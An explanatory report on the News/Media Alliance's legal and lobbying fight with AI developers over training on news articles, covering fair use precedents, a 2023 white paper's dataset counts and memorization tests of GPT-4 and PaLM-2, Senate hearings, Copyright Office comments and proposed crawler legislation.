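# The News/Media Alliance and publishers' fight over AI training data

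## The association and the law it relies on, to mid-2023

The News/Media Alliance is a US trade association that lobbies Congress and federal agencies for its members, who publish newspapers, magazines and news websites. Since 2023 one of its main causes has been a dispute with the companies that build generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request. Developers train these systems on enormous quantities of text, much of it copied from the web, including news sites. The Alliance holds that this copying infringes copyright unless the developer has bought a licence. Developers generally answer that the US legal doctrine of fair use lets them copy without one.

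### The Alliance and its members

For tax purposes the Alliance is a nonprofit business league, like a chamber of commerce. ProPublica's *News Media Alliance* page, which compiles the group's tax filings, lists 2023 revenue of $8.85 million and expenses of $10.7 million, a small budget for a group whose opponents include Google and Meta. The Alliance lobbies, including on routine matters such as postal rates, and researches advertising and audiences for its members. It also has an educational affiliate, the American Press Institute.

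In comments to the US Copyright Office, the News/Media Alliance (2023) claimed to represent more than 2,200 publishers; eight months earlier it had claimed nearly 2,000. In an October release, *News Publishers Deliver Letter to Meta Demanding It Withdraw New Harmful Terms* (2026), it called itself the largest news media trade association and claimed over 2,000. The Alliance refers sometimes to publishers and sometimes to companies or organisations, so the differences between these figures may mean little. A better guide to its importance is its 2023 claim that its members account for nearly 90% of US daily newspaper circulation and include almost 100 magazine companies.

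The group was formed in 1992 as the Newspaper Association of America, through a merger of seven newspaper associations, according to an old copy of the News Media Alliance's *About NMA* page. In 2016 it became the News Media Alliance and admitted digital-only publishers. David Chavern, then its chief executive, told Edmonds (2016), an analyst at the journalism institute Poynter, that the initials NMA suggested the miners' association. The group became the News/Media Alliance on July 1, 2022, the date that MPA (2022), the magazine publishers' association, gave for the merger of the two organizations. Poynter (2022) reported that Hearst and Condé Nast, which belonged to both groups, had started the merger talks and that the newspaper side kept control.

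Danielle Coffey, who had joined the Alliance in 2015 and served as its general counsel, became president and chief executive on June 1, 2023. In announcing the appointment, the Alliance credited Coffey with leading its effort, by then several years old, to win a law requiring large technology platforms to pay publishers.

### The earlier fight with the platforms

The Alliance told the Copyright Office that newspaper revenue from circulation and advertising fell 64%, from $57.4 billion in 2003 to an estimated $20.6 billion in 2020. Magazine revenue roughly halved between 2007 and 2020, and some 2,500 newspapers closed or merged after 2004. These declines happened before ChatGPT, so they aren't evidence of harm from chatbots, but they explain why publishers saw AI as the continuation of an old dispute.

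The Alliance blames much of the decline on the few companies that control online advertising and distribution. The News Media Alliance's *How Google Abuses Its Position as a Market Dominant Platform* (2022) is its fullest statement of that case. The paper was first released in 2020 and is based on more than a year of interviews with members. Its central complaint is that Google shows readers so much of an article that they have no reason to visit the publisher. One example was Accelerated Mobile Pages, a format in which readers see a copy of the article on Google's servers. In a statement on the paper, the Alliance cited reports that 65% of users never click through. Interviews with aggrieved members are good evidence of what publishers experienced, but they can't show how much of the lost revenue Google caused and how much publishers would have lost anyway as advertisers moved online.

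One passage in the Google paper anticipates the later dispute. The Alliance wrote that the terms for Accelerated Mobile Pages were so broad that they might let Google use articles for artificial intelligence without paying.

The Alliance wanted publishers to be allowed to bargain jointly. A single newspaper has little leverage over Google, because leaving the search results would hurt the newspaper far more than Google. A group of publishers would have more, but competitors who agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have removed that risk for six years, and an arbitrator would have set the rates if talks failed, as Johnson (2023) explained in *Deadline*. The economist Hal Singer told a Senate subcommittee that Google and Facebook probably underpaid publishers by billions of dollars a year. His estimate came from a study he did at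 the Alliance's request.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 15 to 7 in September 2022 (Communications Daily) and by 14 to 7 in June 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Results of Executive Business Meeting*, 2023), but it got little further. The Washington Times (2023) reported on the day of the second vote that House Speaker Kevin McCarthy had declared the bill dead in the House and that Senator Alex Padilla, a Democrat, planned to stop it in the Senate.

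Some of the opposition to the bill came from groups that also worry about local news. The advocacy group Free Press argued in *Senate Judiciary Committee Passes a Bad Journalism Bill* (2023) that the money would favour large media conglomerates over small and noncommercial outlets. Public Knowledge, which campaigns on internet policy, objected that the bill would let publishers stop Google and Facebook from linking to their stories and would speed up consolidation. Free Press's objection has carried over to the AI dispute, since payment for text tends to favour whoever owns the most of it.

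The Alliance could rely on copyright without a new statute. Its possible claims depend on where an AI product makes copies.

### How a news article reaches an AI product

There are two routes, and the first is training. A program called a crawler requests a page from the publisher's server, much as a reader's browser would, and saves the first copy. The crawler may belong to an AI developer or to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the public web and offers the archive for free. Raw crawls are full of spam, menus and duplicates, so engineers filter them into a curated dataset, such as Google's C4. This dataset is a second copy, and every developer who downloads it makes another.

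The developer then uses this training data to build a large language model, a program that predicts the next word in a text. Computers load the articles in small batches, the model guesses each next word, and software adjusts billions of numerical settings to improve later guesses. The finished model consists of these settings, not a folder of articles, but it can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data, which is known as memorization. When such a passage appears in an answer, the product has made another copy, which the user can see.

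The second route is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which developers also call grounding. The article need not have been in the training data. When a user asks about this morning's news, the system searches an index or fetches current pages, then adds their text to the model's input along with the question. The model writes an answer from that text. The system makes copies when it stores pages for its index and when it loads their text into the model's input. The answer may also contain a copy if its wording stays close to the source.

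A court could permit one use of articles and forbid the other, because training and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) work differently. Training happens before anyone has asked a question, and the finished model may be used for purposes unrelated to news. RAG draws on a particular article and produces text that a reader might accept as a substitute for it.

The Alliance had a legal theory for the first route well before ChatGPT. It set this out in comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office in January 2020, and sent the same comments to another federal body three years later (News/Media Alliance, 2023). Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it. The Alliance argues that a company that stores news articles in a database has, on the face of it, infringed that right, even if nobody outside the company ever sees them. This argument is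 strong for training, because the copies are complete and lasting, but weaker for text held in a computer's memory for an instant. The Alliance itself excluded copies too brief for the law to treat as "fixed", and for RAG much may depend on the stored index and the answer.

Copyright protects the wording of a news report but leaves the facts free for anyone to use. Defenders of AI training build on this distinction, calling training a "non-expressive" use because the machine treats articles as data and nobody reads them. The Alliance replied that the statute makes no such exception, and that training depends on the part copyright protects. Its example was BERT, a Google language model that interprets each word by the words around it, and so needs the journalist's sentences. This description of the method seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the copying is lawful, because copying that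 would otherwise infringe may still be fair use.

### Fair use and three precedents

Fair use permits some copying without a licence. Judges decide it case by case, and section 107 of the Copyright Act gives them four factors to weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A *transformative* use, one whose purpose or character differs from the original's, has a better chance.
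2. The nature of the copied work. Factual writing usually gets somewhat less protection than fiction.
3. The amount taken, in relation to the whole work.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Three decisions matter most for the Alliance's argument. *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) concerned researchers at the oil company who had photocopied articles from scientific journals for their own files. The federal appeals court in New York held that this was not fair use, in large part because publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house and were losing that income.

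Google scanned millions of library books without permission so that users could search them and see short snippets. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the same court held that this was fair use because the search tool gave people information about the books and the snippets did not replace them.

*Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince, made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine publisher, and Goldsmith got neither payment nor credit. The Supreme Court held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith, because the photograph and the licensed portrait served substantially the same commercial purpose of illustrating magazine stories about Prince.

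*Texaco* is the Alliance's best support on the fourth factor. If publishers can sell licences for AI training, then unlicensed training costs them a sale, even if they lose no readers to a chatbot. This argument has a well-known circularity, because a publisher is owed a fee only if the use isn't fair. The *Texaco* court dealt with it by counting only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

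So the Alliance had to show that such a market existed, and in 2020 its evidence was weak. It pointed to collections of articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, Reuters and *The New York Times* that researchers could license for machine learning. The *Times* collection held 1.8 million articles, but its licence was for noncommercial research, according to a footnote in the same filing. The Alliance also said that major publishers were selling such rights commercially, but it did not identify a contract. Deals that publishers signed later made this part of the argument much stronger.

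*Authors Guild v. Google* is the harder case for publishers, because Google had copied entire books for profit and won. The Alliance answered that Google's tool pointed readers towards the books, whereas training is "a pure act of consumption" that doesn't send readers to the original work. That argument fits an AI product that answers news questions in full. It fits less well when someone uses a model to write software or translate a letter, because it is difficult to name the article that the output replaces. In response, the Alliance denied that a harmless later use can excuse the earlier copying.

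*Warhol* was decided in May 2023, so the 2020 filing could not cite it. The Alliance interpreted the ruling in its October 2023 white paper, *How the pervasive copying of expressive works*, to mean that a use which could serve as a commercial substitute weighs against fair use, however innovative it is. That reading is reasonable, though the Court ruled only on the first fair use factor and only on one magazine licence. A court would still have to decide whether a language model has the same purpose as a newspaper.

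### The first demands on AI developers

The Alliance's first AI statement of 2023 was a February 8 letter to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the president. Coffey, then still general counsel, signed it. The Alliance asked the committee to recommend policies that respect copyright owners' control over their work, including the right to license it, and warned against weakening copyright for the sake of AI competitiveness. For its legal argument, the Alliance attached the 2020 comments, which discuss search engines and voice assistants but never mention chatbots. In those comments, it had asked mainly for stronger enforcement of existing law, with new legislation as a fallback.

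The AI Principles of April 2023 were much more specific. The News/Media Alliance named three uses that developers should have to negotiate for: training on articles, "surfacing" them in responses to users, and "synthesizing" them into summaries or explanations. The last two cover most of what a RAG product does. The Alliance held that permission to appear in a search engine should not count as permission for any of the three. It also rejected opt-out systems, which let developers copy anything a publisher has not told them to leave alone. It wanted developers to disclose whose content they had used and to credit sources prominently in answers, and it wanted companies to be legally responsible for what their systems produce.

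The Alliance's claims also became stronger. In February it had written that AI training infringes copyright "in many cases", which allowed for the case-by-case judgement that fair use requires. By April it was calling any use without express permission a violation of the law, and unlicensed use "stealing". No US court had yet ruled on whether training a generative model is fair use, so the April claim was more a negotiating position than a description of the law.

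In September 2023 the Alliance and 25 other organisations issued the *Global Principles on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The signatories included newspaper associations from Brazil, Japan and South Korea as well as academic publishers. They asked developers and regulators to ensure that training material is accessed lawfully, that copyrighted works are used only with prior authorisation, and that developers identify their sources. The Alliance's release, *Global Publishing, Journalism Organizations Unite to Release Comprehensive Global Principles*, lists further requests, including efficient licensing, clear attribution, and accurate output that does not misrepresent the original. Fair use is a US doctrine, and many of these groups work under copyright laws with narrower exceptions, so they could agree on a demand for prior permission more easily than on a legal argument. Neither set of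 principles proposed a price or measured how much of the publishers' text was in the training data.

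## The white paper of October 2023

The Alliance published a measurement on October 30, 2023, in a white paper arguing that unlicensed training is infringement and not fair use. The paper is 77 pages long, according to Hagy (2023), *Group representing the New York Times and 2,200 others*, in *Fortune*. About half is legal argument by the Alliance's lawyers and two outside litigators. The rest is mostly a technical appendix by the researchers Vince Conitzer, Aakar Gupta and Eric Sodomka and their team, whose work the Alliance supported.

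### How much publisher text the datasets contain

The researchers asked whether publishers make up a larger share of curated datasets than of the web at large. Alliance members volunteered 16 publications, which the appendix identifies only by number, and the researchers counted the web addresses from each in four public collections. They used one Common Crawl snapshot from July and August 2021 as a baseline and compared it with C4, which Google filtered from a 2019 crawl, and with OpenWebText and OpenWebText2. The last two are public imitations of datasets that OpenAI built for GPT-2 and GPT-3 but never released. Both consist of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up.

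| Dataset | Addresses from the 16 publications | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (July/August 2021) | 558,541 | 0.02% |
| C4 | 542,699 | 0.15% |
| OpenWebText | 415,073 | 1.8% |
| OpenWebText2 | 336,515 | 1.97% |

The News/Media Alliance's headline claim, based on these shares, was that curated datasets overweight publisher content by a factor of "over 5 to almost 100". Rounding slightly understated the result, since the 16 individual Common Crawl shares add up to about 0.0176%, which would put OpenWebText2 at roughly 110 times the baseline.

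A dataset can heavily overweight a site that supplies only a small share of its text. If a site supplied 0.01% of the crawl and 0.2% of a curated dataset, it would be overweighted by a factor of 20, but 99.8% of the dataset's text would still come from elsewhere. The 16 publications supply less than 2% of the addresses in OpenWebText2. They are a tiny part of the Alliance's membership, so the share for all publishers must be higher, but the researchers didn't estimate it.

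For the wider picture, the Alliance relied on a *Washington Post* analysis of C4. The analysis ranked news and media third among source categories and found that half of the ten largest sites were news outlets. The Alliance's *AI Talking Points* (2025) still cited the ranking. Coffey overstated it in the Alliance's press release, claiming that developers use members' content "to a greater extent than other sources", although news and media ranked only third.

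The overweighting also varies widely between publications. A single publication accounts for 62% of the OpenWebText2 count. Without it, the overweighting falls from about 110 times to about 45, which is still large. Another publication is underrepresented in C4, where its share is only about half its share of the crawl. The two Reddit-based datasets favour whatever Reddit users liked to share, which raised some publishers' shares far more than others'.

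The baseline has problems too. The Common Crawl snapshot is more recent than all three curated datasets, so some of the difference may come from changes in what Common Crawl collected. Language probably matters more, because the version of C4 in the appendix contains only English pages, whereas Common Crawl covers many languages. Removing the other languages would raise the share of any English-language site, not just news sites.

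Even a perfect comparison would not show why training datasets contain so much news. A filter that discards junk will keep most newspaper articles even if nobody chose newspapers specifically. The Alliance's best reply is that this hardly matters, because developers wanted well-edited prose and publishers had paid for it. That seems right as an argument that articles are useful for training, which is easier to defend than the claim that developers targeted the press.

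The datasets were also partly stand-ins for the data companies actually used. The researchers warned that nobody outside the companies knew what the leading models had trained on, and that their counts shouldn't be read as counts for any commercial model. In the Alliance's defense, Google did use C4, including for the first model behind its Bard chatbot, and outsiders had to use substitutes for the rest because developers kept their training data secret.

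### What GPT-4 and PaLM-2 reproduced

Between August and October 2023, the researchers also tested what OpenAI's GPT-4 (used in ChatGPT) and Google's PaLM-2 (used in Bard) would reproduce. Both models are long out of date, so the results describe models of 2023.

The simplest test used boilerplate, the standard notices that a publisher prints on many pages. When given five words of a *New York Times* notice about letters to the editor, both models produced the next 16. This is good evidence that *Times* pages were in the training data, though a model may memorize a notice repeated thousands of times without memorizing the articles above it.

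In another test, the researchers removed a name from a sentence in a published article and asked the model to restore it. GPT-4 succeeded 25.8% of the time when the prompt identified the newspaper and 17.8% when it gave no hint, a relative improvement of 45%. But a newspaper's name is also a clue to who might be in the story. The researchers checked for this effect with sentences from 2023, published after GPT-4's stated training cutoff. Naming the newspaper raised the score on those sentences too, from 17.2% to 22.3%. The gap between 25.8% and 22.3% could easily be due to chance, since the test used only 628 older and 256 newer sentences.

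The researchers answered that the cutoff was unreliable. GPT-4 gave its cutoff as September 2021, but its answers included information about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, which scientists reported that November. If the cutoff was wrong, the 2023 sentences were a poor control, and the test is weak evidence either way. To their credit, the researchers also listed several other tests in which they found nothing.

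The long passages are much more convincing. For these, the researchers measured the percentage of three-word sequences in GPT-4's answer that also appeared in the original article. They asked a question that pointed to the publisher, then a control question that pointed to Wikipedia. A third prompt gave GPT-4 the article's opening words and told it to continue with "the original unaltered writing".

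| Article | Question pointing to the publisher | Control pointing to Wikipedia | Completion prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boston Globe*, on a secret air marshal programme | 55.2% | 23.6% | 91.3% |
| *Investopedia*, on the cryptocurrency Peercoin | 23.5% | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| *New York Times*, on a Russian military unit | 25.7% | 14.4% | 92.9% |

The *Globe* completion included 231 consecutive words from the article, and the *Times* completion included 226. A model would not produce matches that long by chance, so GPT-4 had clearly memorized large parts of both articles.

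The first column is harder to interpret because the *Globe* and *Investopedia* questions asked for direct quotes and the controls did not, which accounts for some of the gap. The *Times* question makes the fairest comparison because it asked only for information from the newspaper, and the answer still contained 30 consecutive words from the article. The Alliance can also reply that a model can't quote an article it hasn't retained.

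The researchers tried about 25 texts and presented three "with significant results", enough to prove that memorization occurs but not to estimate how often. They raised the possibility that a reader could use a completion prompt to get around a paywall, but had no data on whether anyone did. GPT-4 also sometimes refused on copyright grounds to reproduce the same *Globe* article, so such tests may miss text the model has memorized.

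### The legal argument and the recommendations

The paper's legal half applies the four fair use factors to these findings. The Alliance starts from its 2020 argument that training takes expression as well as facts. It adds a quotation from the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who defends much machine learning but conceded, with a co-author, that systems trained to generate expressive works "copy expression for expression's sake".

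Developers could point to older cases in which courts let engineers copy video-game software to learn how it worked. The Alliance argues that those cases differ because the engineers had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code, whereas anyone can read the facts in a news story. This is a good answer to a developer who claims to want facts, but a weaker one to a developer who wants grammar and usage, which nobody owns and which a computer can extract only by processing a great many sentences.

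The Alliance then argues that the use is commercial and lacks a separate justification. Developers sell subscriptions and are valued in the billions. They also did not have to copy without permission. OpenAI had licensed images from Shutterstock since 2021, and Adobe built an image generator from its own stock library, openly licensed pictures and public-domain work. These examples show that licensing is possible for pictures, but language models need text from far more owners, so the comparison is limited.

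Google and Microsoft were advertising search products that answered questions in full, and the Alliance also argued that no court had excused copying works to build a substitute for them. It again cited a finding that nearly 65% of searches in 2020 ended without a click. Nineteen pages later, it wrote that "less than 65%" of searches led to a click. That is true, since the real figure would be about 35%, but it understates the Alliance's case. Neither number measures harm from AI, because the data predate ChatGPT and many searches that end without a click would never have sent anyone to a newspaper.

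Finally, the Alliance argues that unlicensed training deprives publishers of licence fees. In 2020 it could not name a commercial contract, but by October 2023 it could cite the Associated Press, which had licensed stories to OpenAI that July. The evidence has improved since then. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years.

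The executive summary ends with three recommendations:

1. Developers should be open about the expressive works they use.
2. Policymakers and the industry should recognise that unlicensed training of commercial text generators is infringement.
3. Publishers should be able to license their work efficiently and on fair terms.

The full white paper treats bargaining power as a separate recommendation and calls for the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act. It also repeats the demand from the April principles that permission for search should not count as permission for AI. In comments to the Copyright Office released the same day, the News/Media Alliance asked for measures against scraping from pirate sites and for a way to register online articles in groups. Registration matters because US publishers generally can't sue over a work until they have registered it.

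The transparency proposal follows most directly from the evidence, because the researchers had to work without the real training data. In the second recommendation, the Alliance asks officials to adopt its answer to a question that courts had not yet decided.

### Whether models learn facts

Developers had said that models learn facts, which copyright does not protect. In a section of the white paper headed "LLMs don't learn or reason about facts", the Alliance replied that models retain only the wording in which those facts appeared. It pointed to invented answers, such as a Microsoft chatbot's false account of a *New York Times* theatre review, and to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A".

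"The Reversal Curse", a September 2023 paper by Lukas Berglund and colleagues that the Alliance cites, found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who Pfeiffer's son was. This is a real limitation, and it shows that what a model knows can depend on the order in which its training data presents it. The Alliance goes further and concludes that models hold nothing but wording. If that were so, a model should also fail when someone rephrases a question without reversing it.

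Later research points against the Alliance. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, took an existing model with 8 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and trained it further on a mixture that was 70% Swedish news articles. The best version's score rose from 20.6 to 42.2 out of 100 on a separate set of questions about Sweden, and from 60.1 to 71.4 on general-knowledge quizzes. The model had learned facts that it could use to answer questions. The mixture also contained general Swedish text, including Wikipedia, and the researchers suspect that this explains part of the improvement on the quizzes.

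The Alliance's claim is also hard to reconcile with its argument that chatbots substitute for news publications. People who give up a newspaper for a chatbot presumably do so because they can learn what happened from it, so a model that conveyed no facts would be a poor competitor.

The Alliance's better reply is that the question is "beside the point". A student who learns from a textbook still has to get the book lawfully, and the same could hold for a company whose model learns from articles. The Alliance's legal argument would have been stronger without the claim about facts.

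### What a model loses without news

A month after the white paper, Coffey cited its figures in a statement to senators to rebut the idea that the press is unimportant to training. But the figures are counts of web addresses, which don't measure how much a model depends on the articles. Researchers can only measure that by training similar models with and without the articles and comparing the results.

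The Norwegian government asked for such a test after publishers demanded compensation. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model without publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers, then gave copies of it extra training on different collections. They had access to most of the country's newspapers, with the rights holders' consent. Extra training on newspapers raised the average score by 6.37%. This comparison slightly favors newspapers, because the original model didn't get the extra training. But a copy given the same amount of extra training on fiction got 1.4% worse, so the content must have mattered.

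The benefit nearly vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the amount of text may matter more than its quality, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have included similar material. The second explanation would support the Alliance's case, but the study doesn't show which is right. Some rights holders later objected to the release of the models, and the team retrained them without about a billion words of newspaper text, with about the same performance.

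In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of removing sites from training data. They trained three small models of 1.5 billion parameters on English text. The first used everything in a large web collection. The second left out sites whose robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what to avoid, blocked AI companies. The third also left out 1,158 news publishers, which made up about 4% of the remaining text. The models' average scores on ten general benchmarks were nearly the same, at 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6 respectively.

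The same team wrote 1,000 factual questions from *New York Times* articles. Scores fell from 28.9% with all the training text to 27.5% without the blocked sites and 27.3% without the news publishers. The Alliance would predict a drop, but this one is small enough to be due to chance.

Removing a publisher's website from the training data doesn't remove all of its journalism, though. After the team dropped the blocked sites, the share of documents containing a long verbatim match with a *Times* article fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the text. The Alliance's best reply is therefore that the experiment compares a model trained on the news with one trained on somewhat less of it. The small drop also suggests that a single publisher's refusal has little effect. Common Crawl keeps a separate news archive, which held 1.36 billion articles from about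 103,000 domains by April 2026, according to *Infini-News* (2026).

Other teams have avoided the disputed text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model whose makers left out pages collected years earlier if the sites now block crawlers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes two models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 at a similar size and training budget. Even Llama 2 was almost two years old by then, so this doesn't show that a leading model could do without unlicensed text.

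Such results help both sides. If models need little from newspapers, developers have a reason to offer low fees, but they also have less excuse for copying without permission. The Alliance had itself pointed out that developers could train on plenty of public-domain and openly licensed material.

News seems to matter most for tasks close to journalism. In the Swedish study, the version that did best on the factual questions also improved at writing headlines, opening paragraphs and summaries, but its average on a general Swedish benchmark fell from 58.7 to 57.4. The articles helped only when mixed with other kinds of text. When Borggren and colleagues trained a smaller model on news alone, it got worse even at the journalistic tasks.

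General benchmarks may also miss what publishers contribute, since many test science, common sense and reading comprehension. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of obscure factual knowledge, removed 30.4% of the questions in an earlier version because their source pages belonged to web publishers that had restricted AI use. Not all of those publishers were news organisations, but the removed questions were the sort whose answers may appear on only a few sites. None of these experiments covers retrieval-augmented generation, which depends on current articles.

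## Congress, regulators and licensing, late 2023 to 2026

The Alliance was raising RAG in Washington by the end of 2023. In *Statement of Danielle Coffey* (2023), written for Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's AI forum on November 29, Coffey warned that more and more products fetched fresh news stories to summarise them. She argued that if nobody could pay for the original reporting, the models would have "nothing of quality left to feed on". She wanted developers to buy licences voluntarily, including from groups of publishers.

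### The Senate hearing of January 2024

Coffey repeated most of this on January 10, 2024, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI and journalism. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, presided. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) lists three other witnesses: Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast; Curtis LeGeyt, who led the National Association of Broadcasters; and Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York.

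In her written testimony, *Statement of Danielle Coffey* (2024), Coffey asked Congress and the government to:

- make developers record and disclose the copyrighted material they train on without permission, and link to the sources they summarise
- state that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't cover AI output
- stop companies from making search ranking or advertising depend on a publisher's permission for AI use
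- ensure that scrapers obey websites' terms and automated signals, and put known pirate sites off limits for training

The request about search ranking concerned the risk that publishers would have to leave a search engine's results to stay out of its AI answers. Copyright alone can't solve this problem. Coffey compared it to tying, the antitrust term for making a customer who wants one product accept another. Her argument would hold even if courts decided that training is fair use.

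Coffey's economic evidence was weaker. She said that revenue had fallen 56% since 2014 while traffic to the top 46 news sites had risen 43%, and she blamed the platforms for the gap. But traffic to the biggest sites is poor evidence about the small local papers that were closing.

The publishers' side disagreed on whether Congress should change copyright law. Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024), a law firm's memo, reports that Lynch wanted Congress to declare that using articles for training and output is not fair use. LeGeyt thought new legislation might be premature. Coffey saw room for Congress to act but said that current law gave adequate protection. Her caution made sense, because asking for a rule against training would have implied that existing law allowed it.

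Senators were sympathetic. Blumenthal blamed technology companies for much of the decline in local news and listed licensing and transparency among possible remedies. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked how ordinary people could protect their work. According to Hawley's office in *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans’ Work Products & Images* (2024), the two had already introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection to AI, but Senator Ted Cruz had blocked Hawley's attempt to pass it by unanimous consent in December.

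Jarvis was the only witness to defend AI training as fair use. In *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, Jarvis (2024) pointed out that journalists constantly read one another's work and reuse the facts, and asked whether AI should have the same "right to learn". The comparison works for facts, but a reporter who reads a rival's story doesn't usually keep a complete copy for commercial use. Jarvis also weakened the comparison by warning that language models have "no sense of fact", much as the Alliance had argued in its white paper.

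Jarvis's worry about competition is harder to answer. Requiring developers to license everything would suit companies that can afford it, and he told the hearing that it would hurt small open-source projects trying to compete with them, the Missoula Current reported. He also feared that if reliable news moved behind paywalls, the free web would be left with propaganda and spam.

Both sides cited foreign laws that make platforms pay for news. Lynch and Coffey said that Australian publishers hired more journalists after Australia passed such a law. Jarvis cited Canada, where Meta removed news links to avoid paying. He said Canadian publishers then lost up to a third of their traffic while Facebook lost none. These cases concern links rather than AI, but Canada's shows that publishers have little leverage when a platform can do without them.

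Hawley sent Coffey further questions after the hearing. Coffey (2024) replied in *Questions for the Record* that developers generally did not ask her members for permission before training on their articles. Some let publishers opt out through robots.txt, but she called such tools "blunt and flawed" because no law made a crawler obey them or even identify itself. Hawley also asked about OpenAI's claim that its models reproduced articles only through a "rare bug". Coffey called the reproduction "a feature, not a bug" and cited a hundred examples from *The New York Times*'s lawsuit. The *Times* chose those examples to support its case, so they can't show how often this happens.

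The Senate held another hearing on the subject in July 2025. Four of the five witnesses argued that AI training clearly violated fair use, Publishers Weekly (2025) reported. The fifth, the law professor Edward Lee, advised Congress to let the courts decide first.

### The Copyright Office

The Copyright Office opened a study of AI in August 2023, and the Alliance filed two rounds of comments. On April 29, 2024, its general counsel, Regan Smith, and a consultant met the Office's staff to discuss RAG. The News/Media Alliance's *Summary of ex parte meeting regarding Docket No. 2023-6* (2024) includes the examples they brought. In one, the AI search engine Perplexity answered a question using a paywalled *Wall Street Journal* article. In another, Microsoft's Copilot listed Washington brunch restaurants, and the Alliance checked the list against the restaurant site *Eater*. None of the restaurants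 appeared in *Eater*'s latest article on new brunches, and only two were on its longer list. Copilot's answer could damage *Eater*'s reputation if readers thought the list came from *Eater*, but it is weak evidence of copying.

Smith's team also explained why publishers couldn't easily refuse. Google offered a setting, Google-Extended, that kept a site's text from being used to improve its Gemini products, but not from being used in the AI answers in Google's search engine. To prevent that, a publisher apparently had to block Google's main crawler, which would also affect its place in ordinary search results. The Alliance cited a forecast that the AI answers, which Google was still testing, could reduce publishers' search traffic by up to 60% and cost them up to $2 billion a year in advertising revenue.

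The Alliance asked the Office to analyse RAG separately from training. It called many RAG products "mere Rube Goldberg machines", meaning elaborate ways to do ordinary copying. Courts had already ruled against Meltwater, a service that sent clients excerpts of Associated Press stories, and TVEyes, which let clients watch clips of television news. Those services delivered the original words or pictures, whereas a RAG answer may just paraphrase its sources. The Alliance therefore also cited *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), in which an appeals court held that a biographer's close paraphrase of J. D. Salinger's letters could infringe. But a novelist's unpublished letters get more protection than news reports, which consist largely of facts.

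In May 2025 the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training, which came close to the News/Media Alliance's position on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The Alliance quoted the report's conclusion that RAG is "less likely to be transformative" when the purpose is to summarise retrieved works, such as news articles, rather than link to them.

The Office was more cautious about training. It found that building a generative AI system involves several acts that may infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence or a defence. It also saw a risk of significant harm to the market for copyrighted works in many cases. But it would not say whether training is transformative in general, because one model can serve both transformative and non-transformative purposes. Coffey said the Alliance would have preferred "a stronger conclusion on training of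 news media content".

The report doesn't bind judges, but it gave publishers another reason to sell licences. The Office wrote that the fourth fair use factor, market harm, will count against a developer where licensing options "exist or are likely to be feasible". Each working licence therefore helps the Alliance argue that others are feasible.

The Alliance also said in its response that government intervention in licensing markets would be premature. It preferred voluntary deals for AI, although it had supported arbitration in its earlier fight with the platforms. Jarvis, who agreed with the Alliance on little else, had also objected to compulsory licensing, in which the law lets anyone use a work for a fee without the owner's permission.

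### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

By September 2026 publishers were lobbying for a narrower law. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would impose fines of up to $53,000 per violation for AI crawlers that hide their identity (Stan, 2026, *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*). More than 300 publishing executives, including some from Condé Nast and Hearst, went to Washington to promote the bill (Guaglione, 2026, *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*). The Alliance runs a resource centre on it.

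Banning crawlers from disguising their identity would address one of Coffey's complaints from 2024. If a crawler must give its real name, a publisher can block it, or charge or sue its owner. But as Stan describes the law, it would only prohibit the disguise, so a crawler that identified itself and copied the articles anyway might not break it.

The bill also avoids the question of fair use, which may help it politically. Pachal (2026) writes in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that the Trump administration sees any concession on copyright as helping China win the AI race. The Justice Department has backed developers on training in court. Pachal also cites a finding by DataDome that scraping rose 185% in a year. DataDome sells protection against bots and so profits from alarm about them, but its figure fits what publishers report.

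### Letters to companies and governments

On April 29, 2026, the Alliance also wrote directly to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*, that had opted out of its web archive. The Alliance urged the nonprofit to honour their requests to delete archived material from dozens of websites, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Deletion would keep the articles out of future downloads but would not remove them from copies that developers already have.

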